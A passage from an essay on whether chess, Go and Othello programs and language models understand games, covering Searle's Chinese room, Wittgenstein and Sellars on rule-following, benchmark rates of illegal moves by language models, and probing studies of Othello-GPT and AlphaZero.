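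An engine also partly represents an opponent, since its search allows for the other side's best replies. This is enough for strong play, and human players often advise one another to ignore the person across the board. But to a human player, an opponent is also a person who may be tired, disappointed, or a good-natured grandfather, and the engine doesn't need any of this information.

On the functional view, a symbol gets its meaning from its relations to other symbols in the system. Stockfish has almost nothing that could give meaning to a symbol for "game". People understand games partly by contrast with work, quarrels and war, and Stockfish has no symbols for those. It doesn't need a symbol for "game" to play chess, because everything it handles is a position, a move or a score. So someone who rejects Searle's argument entirely can still deny that Stockfish understands that chess is a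 game.

### Lyre's own answer

Lyre concludes that AlphaGo does not play Go, at least on the view of games that he takes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Wittgenstein imagined a god who creates a country in the wilderness for two minutes, an exact copy of part of England. Someone there is doing just what an English mathematician does when calculating. Lyre takes Wittgenstein to mean that this person is not calculating, because the practice of mathematics doesn't surround him. Lyre argues that games also depend on a shared public practice, and that AlphaGo takes no part in the practice of Go. He calls this dependence social grounding, and says that the functional role of moves gives them meaning only within the game.

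He admits that Wittgenstein's view is radical and controversial. If the god copied a grandmaster in the middle of a game, many people would say that the copy was playing chess for those two minutes. AlphaGo also had some contact with human practice, since it played Lee Sedol in a public match and its first training data came from human games. Lyre says that translation programs have an indirect social grounding because they learn from texts by people who belong to a language community. By the same reasoning, AlphaGo should have a little social grounding, while its successor AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, should have none. AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo by 100 games to 0, so strong play doesn't depend on this grounding.

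### What changes with language models

Unlike the engines, language models are trained on text that connects "game" with cheating, boredom, tennis and bedtime, and "win" with prizes and bad losers. Lyre argued that because people who knew the world wrote such texts, patterns in them carry information about the world as well as about grammar. He was writing about earlier programs such as Google Translate, but his argument fits current models better. He expected that a system combining fluent conversation with knowledge from the internet could become a real part of the language community, and he saw no convincing reason to deny it proper grounding. He also treats grounding as a matter of degree.

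Searle would presumably reply that more text is just more symbols, so a library of chess books in Chinese wouldn't help the man in the room understand the game. When critics suggested putting the computer in a robot with a camera, he answered that the man would merely receive an extra stream of digits.

This reply is stronger for hamburgers than for chess, because text can only describe a hamburger but can contain an actual chess game. Players of correspondence chess send each other moves in notation, and those moves are the game. A model trained on game records has therefore been trained on chess itself, although it has only indirect information about the players' pleasure and boredom.

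A model may explain correctly how a knight moves and still propose an illegal knight move. The word "knight" in a conversation and the letter N in a game record are used differently, and training may capture one use better than the other. Bhaskar and colleagues' QUEEN reverses the arrangement in Searle's room, because its language model can talk about chess while a separate network supplies most of the playing strength. Someone who accepts the systems reply might credit the combined system with understanding, provided the reasons it gives affect its choice of move.

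Models' statements about their own understanding are weak evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 2024 ChatGPT said it understood English words but, when asked about Searle, agreed that his argument applied to it and that it didn't truly understand meaning. A model can easily produce either answer from text that people have written.

### Whether understanding requires consciousness

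Searle's review contrasts Deep Blue with Kasparov, who "was consciously looking at a chessboard" and thinking about what victory or defeat would mean. The chess room doesn't depend on this contrast, since it concerns the step from symbols to meaning. Searle told Kurzweil that manipulating symbols isn't enough for thought of any kind, "conscious or unconscious". He later tied meaning more closely to consciousness, and by 2010 he was summarizing the Chinese room as proof that running a program isn't enough for consciousness or for intentionality, the property of being about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the 1980 argument does not directly support this shift.

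Others agree that consciousness is necessary. The philosopher Terry Horgan holds that a state can be about something in its own right only if there is something it feels like to be in it. Harnad argues that even a robot whose symbols were connected to the world would lack feeling, including the feeling of understanding. Chess players know that feeling from suddenly seeing why a sacrifice works, and the experience can seem to be the understanding itself.

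Critics reply that people credit toddlers and dogs with some understanding of language without first settling what they experience. Parents and teachers also judge a child's understanding by the child's responses. In the encyclopedia's example, someone is asked for the sum of 5 and 7, consciously experiences hearing a question about 10 and 14, and still answers 12. If she later said that the question was about 10 and 14, her listeners would have reason to doubt that she understood it. But if everything she said and did fitted 5 and 7, the odd experience would make no noticeable difference.

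Philosophers take this further with zombies, imaginary beings who behave exactly like people but have no experiences. If understanding requires consciousness, zombies don't understand English, yet nobody could tell them from people who do. Natural selection couldn't have favored one over the other either, so it is unclear how real understanding could have evolved for its advantages. The roboticist Hans Moravec, like Dennett, thinks it makes sense to attribute thoughts to machines for the same reasons we attribute them to people. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks Searle is only exploring how English speakers use the word "understand", and that nothing scientific depends on it.

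The zombie argument doesn't prove that consciousness is irrelevant, because a difference can exist without anyone being able to detect it. Human chess is a more ordinary problem for Searle, because strong players often see a good move before they can explain it, and Searle supposes that Kasparov had unconscious thoughts about the position. A defender of Searle can reply that these thoughts count as understanding because they belong to someone who is conscious and can bring some of them to mind. That reply seems more persuasive when applied to caring about winning than to knowing how a knight moves.

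Searle concedes that he can't prove a computer isn't conscious, any more than he can prove that the chair he is sitting on isn't. He rules out consciousness in both on neurobiological grounds. If understanding chess requires consciousness, then judging whether Stockfish understands it depends on a theory of how brains produce consciousness, and Searle says that science has very little idea how they do it.

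## Following rules and merely conforming to them

The rules of chess give a knight its functional role, so whether a program understands what a knight is depends partly on how the program relates to those rules. Stockfish never plays an illegal move, while a child who has been learning for a month sometimes does. Many people would still say that the child follows the rules and that Stockfish only behaves in a way that fits them.

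### Rules that make a game possible

The philosopher John Rawls pointed out in 1955 that some actions exist only inside a practice. Anyone can throw a ball or swing a piece of wood without having heard of baseball, but nobody can steal a base or strike out unless a game of baseball is going on. John Searle called rules that make an activity possible constitutive rules. Without the rules of chess, for example, people could push pieces of wood around, but they couldn't give checkmate. Searle contrasted these with regulative rules, which govern things people could do anyway. Reiland's *Constitutive Rules* gives the example of a ban on turning right at a red light, which drivers could do before the ban was introduced.

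Searle wrote in 1969 that playing chess means acting in accordance with at least a large subset of its rules. On a literal reading, a program that makes only legal moves is playing chess. Reiland disagrees, arguing that a player has to put the rules in force for herself or accept that they are in force. Someone who accepts a rule has beliefs that match it, judges her own and other people's actions by it, disapproves of breaches and lets others judge her by it. If Reiland is right, a program that makes only legal moves is not necessarily playing chess.

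Rules also define the pieces. Ludwig Wittgenstein said in 1929 that a pawn "is the sum of rules for its moves", and Gustafsson, in *Wittgenstein on using language and playing chess*, sees a puzzle here. If a bishop is whatever moves diagonally, a piece that goes from c1 to b3 could be a bishop moving illegally or a knight moving legally. Gustafsson's solution is that players identify a piece by its history in the game. The bishop that started on c1 remains a bishop wherever a player puts it. Two players with only 31 objects can even agree that there is a bishop on the empty square c1, and then move it and capture with it. So to recognize an illegal move, a player has to know how bishops move and keep track of which piece is the bishop.

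In section 31 of his *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines someone showing a learner a chess piece and saying "This is the king". The words explain how to use the piece only if the learner already knows the rules and just has to learn what the king looks like. Explaining how the king moves also helps only a learner who already knows what a piece in a game is, perhaps from playing or watching other games. A language model has at least been trained on text about other games, whereas a chess engine doesn't need that background because nobody explains the king to it.

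### Fitting a rule and following it

Wittgenstein also describes a pupil who has learned to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, gets everything right up to 1000, and then writes 1004. As Reiland notes, the pupil may have been using a different principle all along. His first 500 numbers fitted both "add two" and "add two up to 1000 and four after that". Any stretch of behaviour fits many rules, and a person follows one of them only if her grasp of that rule helps to explain what she does. Likewise, a program that has made a million legal moves has conformed to the rules of chess and to countless other sets of rules that differ only in positions it hasn't met.

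In section 200 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines two people from a tribe that has no games. They sit at a board and go through the moves of a game of chess, even with all the usual thoughts and feelings. He says that if we saw them, we would say they were playing chess. He then supposes that they yell and stamp their feet instead, and that suitable rules would translate this into a game of chess. He asks what right we would have to say that they were playing a game. Both performances correspond to a legal game, so that correspondence can't be all we go by when we say that people are playing. In section 199, he says that playing chess is a custom, as are giving an order and obeying a rule. Like the stamping, the numbers inside a chess engine don't look like a game.

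The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars showed that following a rule can't always mean knowing a statement of it and acting on that statement. If it did, a child learning a first language would need to understand statements of the rules for using its words. Those statements would be in some language, which she would have to learn beforehand from statements in yet another language, and so on without end. Huemer (2020), in *Rule-governed Practices in the Natural World*, observes that someone might have created chess by writing down its rules, but nobody could have created the first language that way.

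Sellars described a kind of behaviour between following a rule and merely conforming to one, as planets conform to Kepler's laws. He called it pattern-governed behaviour. By his 1974 definition, reproduced in Waggish's *Sellars on Following a Rule*, such behaviour shows a pattern because reinforcement has strengthened the tendency to produce the pattern and weakened the tendency to depart from it. A small child says "red" when she sees red things because adults encourage her when she does and correct her when she doesn't. She doesn't intend to follow a rule, but her success is no accident, since the adults know the rule and train her by it. At the beginning she only needs to be trainable, so the regress never starts. Later she learns to state rules herself and to correct other people.

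Sellars's definition also describes how people train neural networks. A network that makes legal moves because training strengthened that tendency does more than merely conform to rules, as a planet does, but it does not follow them in the way the adults do. A hand-written engine fits the definition badly, because nobody had to reinforce its legal moves.

Huemer adds that following a rule requires resilience and a continuing readiness to adjust to other people who share the practice. He also believes that an outside observer can't establish whether someone is following a rule or only behaving in a regular way. If he is right, no test of a program could settle the question. But parents form reasonable opinions about whether a child is following a rule, mostly by watching what the child does when somebody breaks it.

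### What a player does about an illegal move

*Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* explains and criticizes the philosopher John Haugeland's account of chess, which is built on this kind of reaction. In Haugeland's account, a player has mundane skills, such as recognizing the pieces, moving them, telling a diagonal from a straight line and noticing that her king is in check. She also has constitutive skills, which let her tell whether what happens on the board follows the rules. And she is committed to the rules, with what Haugeland calls "a resolve not to stand for it" when something violates them. She finds out what went wrong and corrects it, or gives up the game if she can't.

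Suppose the six-year-old girl notices that her grandfather's only bishop, which has been on dark squares all afternoon, is now on a light one. She has identified both the piece and the colour of the square correctly, but she knows that a bishop can't move from a dark square to a light one, so something must have happened. They work out that his sleeve knocked it. If she had ignored the problem and played on, every later move might have been legal, but on Haugeland's account she would no longer have been treating the piece as a bishop.

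*Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* objects that Haugeland puts constitutive standards beyond correction. If all cats turned out to be robots, he would have to say that there had never been any cats, whereas the natural conclusion is that people had been wrong about cats. The objection has less force for chess, where people do decide the standards. Even there, Haugeland has to say that strictly speaking there are no illegal chess moves, only events that look like them. The international rules for standard games, by contrast, provide for illegal moves. A player who completes one has to take it back, and the opponent gets two extra minutes. A second offence normally loses the game.

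Stockfish first generates moves that suit each piece, then discards those that would leave its own king in check. It therefore generates some illegal moves but can't choose one. This makes it slightly different from a tram, which keeps to its route because it runs on rails rather than because it has agreed to, as a bus driver has. Being unable to choose an illegal move doesn't by itself prove that Stockfish lacks commitment to the rules, since some people are so honest that they couldn't bring themselves to cheat, and nobody thinks less of their honesty for it.

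An honest player's response to someone else breaking a rule is more informative, and the engine does badly by that standard. In the test from *Beyond Accuracy*, Stockfish scored an impossible position as if nothing were wrong. In ordinary use, other software catches illegal moves before they reach the engine. A programmer could easily add a similar check to Stockfish. The engine would then have a crude constitutive skill, but it still wouldn't try to find out what had gone wrong, and it would apply the opposite rule in the same way if someone edited the check.

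Haugeland's verdict on artificial intelligence, in a 1979 paper, was that computers don't give a damn. A critic could reply that this assumes what is in dispute. If a program noticed an impossible position, traced the error, proposed a repair and refused to continue without one, it would be hard to say what part of resolve it lacked, except perhaps a feeling. Current engines do none of this, so the dispute doesn't affect the answer for them.

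### MuZero and rules that a program learns in part

Whereas AlphaZero relies on coded rules at every step of its search, its successor MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2020, has to learn what its moves lead to. It uses three learned functions:

$$s_0=h(o),\qquad (r_k,s_k)=g(s_{k-1},a_k),\qquad (p_k,v_k)=f(s_k).$$

In MuZero, the function $h$ turns the observed position $o$ into an internal state $s_0$. In chess, $o$ includes the last 100 positions, because some draws depend on earlier positions. The function $g$ takes a state and a move $a_k$ and predicts the immediate reward $r_k$ and the next state. The function $f$ gives a probability for each move, $p_k$, and an estimate of the final result, $v_k$. MuZero searches much as AlphaZero does, but it moves through predicted states instead of real positions. Training corrects the predicted rewards, probabilities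 and results, but it doesn't require the internal states to resemble a chessboard.

MuZero still gets some help with the rules. At the start of each search, the game program supplies the legal moves in the current position, and MuZero considers only those. Deeper in the search it has no such list and could try an illegal move, but the network soon learns to give hardly any probability to moves that never occur in its training games. The search also has no signal that the game has ended, so it can continue past checkmate, and the network learns to keep predicting the same result from there. With this arrangement, MuZero played chess about as well as AlphaZero.

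The moves MuZero plays are legal because the game program excludes all others. Its imagined moves are mostly legal because of training, so they are pattern-governed in Sellars's sense. But training does little to teach the network the difference between illegal moves and terrible ones. Strong players don't move a knight in a straight line, and they don't make legal moves that throw away the queen, so the network learns to give both kinds of move a low probability. The six-year-old knows the difference, since she may tell her grandfather that he isn't allowed to make the knight move but will gladly take his queen if he gives it away.

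### How often language models break the rules

A language model, which learns the rules from text, can state a rule and still break it. How often it does so depends heavily on the model and the set-up.

Some of the best recent evidence comes from *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which tested leading models as of February 2026. Each model received the position and the moves so far, but no list of legal moves. If it gave an illegal or unreadable move, it was told only that the move was invalid and could try again up to three times. A fourth failure lost the game. Google's Gemini 3 models needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game on average, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 typically needed well under one. OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 sometimes needed between about 0.5 and 1.7. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five and often more than ten. If a game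 lasts 40 moves a side, the Gemini models made fewer than one bad attempt per 200 moves, and the weakest models made at least one per eight moves.

Liu and colleagues counted illegal moves separately from answers that their software couldn't read, and compared games with and without a list of legal moves. Their results for models from 2025 include these:

| Model | List of legal moves | Unreadable answers | Illegal moves |
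|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | No | 51.1% | 1.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 31.8% | 0.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | Yes | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | No | 16.9% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Chess | Yes | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-8B-Chess | No | 0.0% | 30.7% |

Only 47 per cent of o3's answers contained a legal move, but nearly all the failures were formatting errors, which have little to do with chess. Qwen3-8B-Chess, a small model trained for the game, almost always plays legal moves when it can pick from a list of them. Without the list, nearly a third of its moves are illegal, so much of its apparent knowledge of the rules came from the list.

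Other studies count illegal moves differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* counts unreadable answers as illegal moves. With some methods, *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) gives a model ten attempts and counts a failure only if all ten are invalid. Kolasani and colleagues let models request the legal moves. On its medium reasoning setting, o3 won all 48 games against an opponent that moved at random by checkmate, so none ended because of a wrong action. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 73.6 per cent of its games without an interruption.

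When weaker models in Game Arena needed many retries, only about 10 to 20 per cent of the retries came in the first half of the game, which Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute partly to memorized openings. A common mistake was proposing a move that left the king in check. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), which examines chess commentary by language models, finds that open-weight models often put pieces on the wrong squares. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 mostly avoid this, but without tools they lose track of the position after several moves of a variation.

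These failures are what one would expect from a player who knows how bishops move but has forgotten where the bishop is. An illegal move can come from ignorance of the rule or from a mistaken picture of the board, and counting illegal moves doesn't show which. Researchers can partly distinguish the two by reading the board position from a network's internal activity, as they have with Othello-GPT, a network trained on records of Othello games.

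Two further tests come closer to Haugeland's constitutive skills, because they require models to judge whether something fits the rules. *Beyond Accuracy* gave models 500 impossible positions and told them to check each one and refuse to score it if it was illegal. The models refused between 44.2 and 96.0 per cent of the time. In *RetroChessBench*, Pricope (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra twelve problems that require working out how a position could have arisen. The model failed in 22 of 24 attempts without tools and in 18 of 24 when it could run code. It rejected legal histories and treated a piece that was temporarily in the way as if it could never move.

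Pricope's result shows that knowing each rule, and even being able to do research mathematics, doesn't guarantee seeing what the rules allow together. It doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra is ignorant of the rules, because the sample is small and many good chess players would find such problems very hard. In *Beyond Accuracy*, the prompt told the models to look for violations, so even the 96 per cent figure measures only how well they can find violations when told to, and whether they would look without being told remains untested.

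### Changing the starting position or the rules

A program that has only learned which moves go with familiar positions should start breaking the rules in unfamiliar ones. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested this with a network of about 270 million parameters. They trained it on about 525 million positions, each paired with the move Stockfish rated best. They excluded all positions in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, such as three white queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. The network could output any move, legal or not.

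| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 56.3% |
| More pieces of a kind than at the start | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Up to 15 white knights and 4 white rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

On boards crowded with knights, the network was very poor at finding good moves but usually still made legal ones. This is strong evidence that it had learned something general about how the pieces move. In a set of 1,000 unusual puzzles, it made only four illegal moves, each with a pinned piece, meaning one that would expose its own king by moving. A piece was pinned in 342 positions, so the network handled nearly all of them correctly. Its training examples showed one good move per position and never marked a move as illegal, but it still learned to give legal moves generally higher probabilities than illegal ones. This suggests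 that such training can teach some of the difference between a bad move and a forbidden one.

This network could not have learned the rule that a game can end in a draw when the same position occurs three times, because its only input is the current board. Opponents on the website Lichess therefore drew with it easily by repetition.

Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play two variants of chess. In Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns, 99.36 per cent of its moves were legal, and its Lichess rating was about the same as in ordinary chess. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. The network still moved legally 95.96 per cent of the time, but it won only 76 of 500 games against weakened versions of Fairy-Stockfish, a program built to play variants. (The paper gives 76 as its wins with Black alone, but the table of results makes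 that the total for both colours.)

The Horde result is weak evidence about whether the network can understand a new aim, because the network was given only a strange position and never told that the aim had changed. The ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde, since its code is written for games in which both sides try to give checkmate. A person who knows only chess can switch to Horde after hearing the new rules explained in two sentences. So a fairer test would be to describe the new rules to the player first, which is possible with a language model.

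*LUDOBENCH* (2026) tests language models on Ludo, a race game with dice, and states the rules in the prompt. DeepSeek-Chat and Claude 3.5 Haiku made illegal moves less than 1 per cent of the time, while Llama 4 Scout did so 8 per cent of the time and the small model Qwen 2.5 7B about 40 per cent. Qwen-Plus was wrong in 4 per cent of cases overall but in 43 per cent of those where the roll would take a piece past the finishing square, so its difficulty was evidently with one particular rule. But models are also trained on text about Ludo, so a good score doesn't prove that they were using the rules in the prompt.

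Changing a familiar game removes much of that doubt. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu, Linlu Qiu and colleagues asked language models whether short chess openings were legal, first in normal chess and then with the knights and bishops starting on each other's squares. GPT-4 was far less accurate with the swapped pieces, though it is now an old model and the result shouldn't count against its successors. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) reverses the task by having models work out how unfamiliar pieces move, such as a piece that always goes exactly two squares diagonally. The model states the rule in words, and GPT-4o judges whether it means the same as the real one. The paper reports that reasoning at length can make models worse at this. Working out the purpose of a completely unexplained game is harder still.

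Success with changed rules is evidence that a model isn't relying on memorized moves. If a model reads that bishops now move like knights and plays accordingly for forty moves, the statement of the rule is helping to produce its behaviour. This meets the condition that a person's grasp of a rule must help explain what she does, though it doesn't show that the model would object if its opponent moved a bishop diagonally. Failure is harder to interpret, because an old habit can override a rule that is understood. A British driver in France may know that she should keep to the right and still turn into the left-hand lane.

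### People who break rules they know

Illegal moves alone can't prove that a language model isn't following rules, because people who know the rules make illegal moves too. A grandmaster in a fast game may overlook a check and make a move that leaves her king in check, but nobody concludes that she doesn't know the rule. She can state it, she accepts the correction at once, and she would have claimed the penalty if her opponent had done the same. Someone who cheats also knows the rule she is breaking. Similarly, Stockfish's record of legal moves doesn't prove that Stockfish is following rules.

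This defence works better for a model that needs one retry in five games, which is about the rate of slips we would forgive in a person. A model that needs ten in every game is more like a beginner who can recite the rules but hasn't yet learned to use them. Recovering after a correction is some evidence of knowledge, especially in Game Arena, where the model has to work out for itself what was wrong. But with three retries, it may just try different moves until one is accepted. An apology, like a model's other statements about itself, is even weaker evidence.

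The grandmaster would also stop the game if her opponent left his king in check, without being asked to watch for this. A model in Game Arena never has the chance to do so, because the software rejects every illegal move before the other player sees it.

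## What trained networks represent about positions and plans

A game record shows which moves a network played but not how it chose them. To find out whether a network keeps track of the board or works out what will happen next, researchers examine the numbers it computes between receiving its input and producing a move. Much of this work began with a game simpler than chess.

### A network that never saw the board

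In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one enemy disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The player with more discs at the end wins.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on lists of moves. Each move was one of 60 arbitrary symbols, one for each square that is empty at the start of the game. The input did not specify that E5 is next to E6, that there are two colours or that there is a board. The researchers trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on games from a collection of about 140,000 championship games.

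The version trained on random games picked an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time in games that were new to it, compared with 5.17 per cent for the championship version and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. To rule out memorization, Li and colleagues trained another version without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was 0.02 per cent even on sequences it had never seen, which a lookup table of past games would not have contained.

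### How a probe works

Othello-GPT has eight layers, and after each layer its working state for the latest move is a list of 512 numbers. To test whether those numbers encode what is on square E6, a researcher can run the network on the opening moves of many games and save the 512 numbers from one layer each time. She then works out from the rules what is on E6 after those moves. She trains a small model, called a probe, on 80 per cent of these examples to predict the contents of the square from the numbers, and tests it on the rest. The network doesn't change during this process.

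The simplest kind is a linear probe. It scores "black", "white" and "empty", each with its own weighted sum of the 512 numbers, and picks the highest. Li and colleagues found that linear probes got at least 20.4 per cent of squares wrong, only a little better than on an untrained copy of the network. A probe with an extra layer got 1.7 per cent wrong at the network's best layer, compared with more than 25 per cent on the untrained copy. The researchers concluded that the network stored the board in a nonlinear form.

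Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, revised that conclusion. They found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. Because the players alternate, a black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, and a linear probe can't easily capture that switch. When they changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe was right 99.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.0 per cent for the colour labels. So a probe may fail only because the researcher chose the wrong labels.

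### Why a successful probe is not enough

A successful probe can also mislead. The list of moves determines the board, so a sufficiently powerful probe might itself compute the position from traces of the moves. Researchers can check for this by comparing the result with one from an untrained network, which also passes on some information about the moves but has learned nothing about Othello.

It is harder to rule out that a network contains the information but doesn't use it. A chess player's handwriting on her scoresheet may show that she is short of time, but she doesn't consult her handwriting to choose a move. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) reports that Othello networks with few layers do not use their representation of the board to choose moves.

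To test whether a network uses the information a probe reads, researchers change the network's internal numbers and check whether its predicted next move changes. Suppose it is Black's turn, with a black disc on C4, a white disc on D4 and nothing on E4. Black can play on E4 because that traps the white disc. If no other line makes E4 legal, changing D4 from "yours" to "mine" in the network's internal record should make it stop predicting E4. The list of moves it received still implies that E4 is legal, so any change in the prediction must come from the altered record.

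Nanda and colleagues made this change by simple addition:

$$x' = x+\alpha\,p.$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers at a layer, $p$ is the direction that the probe associates with "mine", and $\alpha$ sets the size of the push. The researchers applied the push at every layer in 1,000 test cases. If the altered board had $N$ legal moves, they took the network's top $N$ predictions and counted two kinds of error: illegal moves that were included and legal moves that were left out. The push reduced the average number of errors, measured against the altered board, from 2.72 to 0.10. Erasing a disc instead of changing its owner reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

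Li and colleagues had already got similar results with a more complicated method, and their tests included 1,000 boards that can't arise in legal play. The average number of errors on these boards fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is the best evidence that the network works out its moves from the board, because it couldn't have learned from any game which moves to play in an impossible position.

The board record explains only part of what the network does. From about the thirtieth move, Nanda and colleagues sometimes found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common as the game went on. Late in a game, most of the few empty squares are legal moves, so the network may also use a shortcut. It still uses the board record at that stage, since changing the record in late positions changed the predictions as expected.

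The Othello-GPT result also holds for other models. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board. They reported up to 99 per cent accuracy with a method that needs no labelled boards, and the models had learned very similar features.

### Testing whether the board is coherent

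A network can make legal moves almost every time without having a good model of the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a simplified version of Connect Four. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and nobody wins. A move is legal if its column has room. On a board with 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, although it keeps no record of the board.

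Their alternative is to compare the continuations a network allows after different sequences of moves. On a board with three rows, the sequences 1, 2 and 2, 1 both leave one disc in each of the first two columns. The compression test checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both, as it should, because the positions are the same. The distinction test checks whether the network distinguishes positions that differ, such as those after 1, 2 and 1, 1. All seven columns are still open in both, so the next move alone can't reveal whether the network distinguishes them. The next two moves can, because the continuation 1, 1 is legal after 1, 2, but after 1, 1 it would put a fourth disc in a column with room for three.

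Let $L(s)$ be the set of continuations that the network allows after a sequence $s$, and let $B$ be the set of continuations that are legal after $s_1$ but break the rules after $s_2$ with their last move. One of the scores, recall, is the share of these that the network treats correctly:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{|B\cap(L(s_1)\setminus L(s_2))|}{|B|}.$$

The random program allows every move in every position, so it passes the compression test but has a recall of 0. A second score, precision, is the share of the network's distinctions that are real.

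Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to both versions of Othello-GPT. They also replaced some of each network's moves with other legal moves chosen at random and counted how many games remained legal.

| Result | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Distinction, recall | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Legal games, 1% of moves replaced | 66% | 99% |
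| Legal games, 10% of moves replaced | 5% | 97% |

The championship network's score of zero may be partly unfair. The test counts a move as allowed only if the network gives it a probability above 1 per cent, and a network trained on expert games can be expected to give a legal but foolish move less than that. The order of the moves that led to a position may also reveal something about the players, and so about what they will do next. But neither point explains why replacing a few moves with unexpected legal ones was enough to make the championship network play illegally.

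The network that Nanda and colleagues studied was trained on random games, and it passed almost perfectly. So these results don't refute the evidence for its internal board, even though the paper concludes overall that such models are much less coherent than they seem. They do show that training on good play can produce a worse model of the rules than training on random play. There were also more than a hundred times as many random games, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from their variety.

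The paper's main example is a set of networks trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. They gave valid directions at least 96 per cent of the time, and a probe could read the current intersection from their internal activity in more than 90 per cent of cases. But the street map that the researchers reconstructed from one network's routes contained streets with impossible directions. A network can apparently encode its current position on each occasion without encoding a consistent map.

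### Using the board for something new

A player who knows what is on the board can use that knowledge for more than choosing a move, such as working out which side has more discs. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether networks trained on Othello games have this flexibility.

Researchers gave every board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, trained a network a little further on a small sample of labelled games, and recorded its predictions for other games. They then repeated this with new labels. A network that sorts games by board should predict the same label for two games that lead to the same board, and should often predict different labels when the boards differ. The most relevant design, a transformer like Othello-GPT, gave matching predictions for the same board 70.3 per cent of the time, compared with 70.8 per cent for an untrained transformer.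 In four other designs, earlier training on Othello made matching predictions more common for games that led to the same board, but also for games that led to different boards.

When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to draw the board, it often put discs of the wrong colour on some squares, but the incorrect board still allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The network had recovered enough of the board to find those moves. The networks also tended to group together different boards that allowed the same next moves. In a related experiment, a network predicted the orbits of planets almost perfectly, but when the researchers trained it to predict gravitational forces, its answers implied a different, nonsensical law for each sample of solar systems.

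These results are hard to compare with the earlier ones because the networks were different. One passage of the paper gives the share of the networks' top predictions in Othello that were legal as about 90 per cent, and another gives it as nearly 100 per cent. If the lower figure is right, these networks were much weaker than Othello-GPT. The findings are also compatible with the intervention results. A network may have a board record that controls its moves and still not use it when trained on a new task. As Vafa and colleagues point out, several summaries of a game may be readable from the same activity, and a standard probe can't show which of them the network uses.

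### Human ideas in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked in the network for ideas that human players use to judge a position. They had no reason to probe for the contents of a square, because AlphaZero receives the board as its input. AlphaZero learned from games against itself, so any human ideas in the network could not have come from human games.

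The researchers took definitions of chess ideas from the scoring formulas of conventional engines. The ideas ranged from passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can block or capture on the way to promotion) to mobility and king safety. Linear probes could predict many of them from the network's internal activity. As a check, the researchers also tried to predict the ideas directly from the input. Many were easier to predict from the internal activity, so the network had partly computed them.

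They also followed AlphaZero's network through its training and found that many of the ideas appeared at about the same early stage, when its choice of moves was also changing quickly. At first, its estimates of who was winning depended mostly on material, the value of the pieces on each side. King safety and mobility became important much later. A second training run developed in a very similar way. People teach these ideas in roughly the same order, and the game itself may favour that order, although AlphaZero's choice of openings did not follow the history of human play.

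McGrath and colleagues say that their method can show correlation but "not causation in any forms". A probe that finds king safety may be detecting something else that usually accompanies it. Their evidence is therefore like the evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board, as it stood before anyone had tried to change that representation.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for ideas that people don't have. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for some task and free of irrelevant detail, and they required that it could be taught. Their method looked for directions in the network's activity that are associated with a particular plan over several moves. It discarded directions that added nothing to what human games contain, and those that didn't help another program that learns from examples. The researchers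 then chose positions in which the remaining concepts were especially clear.

Four leading grandmasters tried to solve such positions, studied AlphaZero's moves, and were then better at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose. In one position, most players would continue the attack on the enemy king by capturing with a rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to its own first rank and regroups on the other side of the board. The grandmasters' comments suggested that they understood and appreciated such plans.

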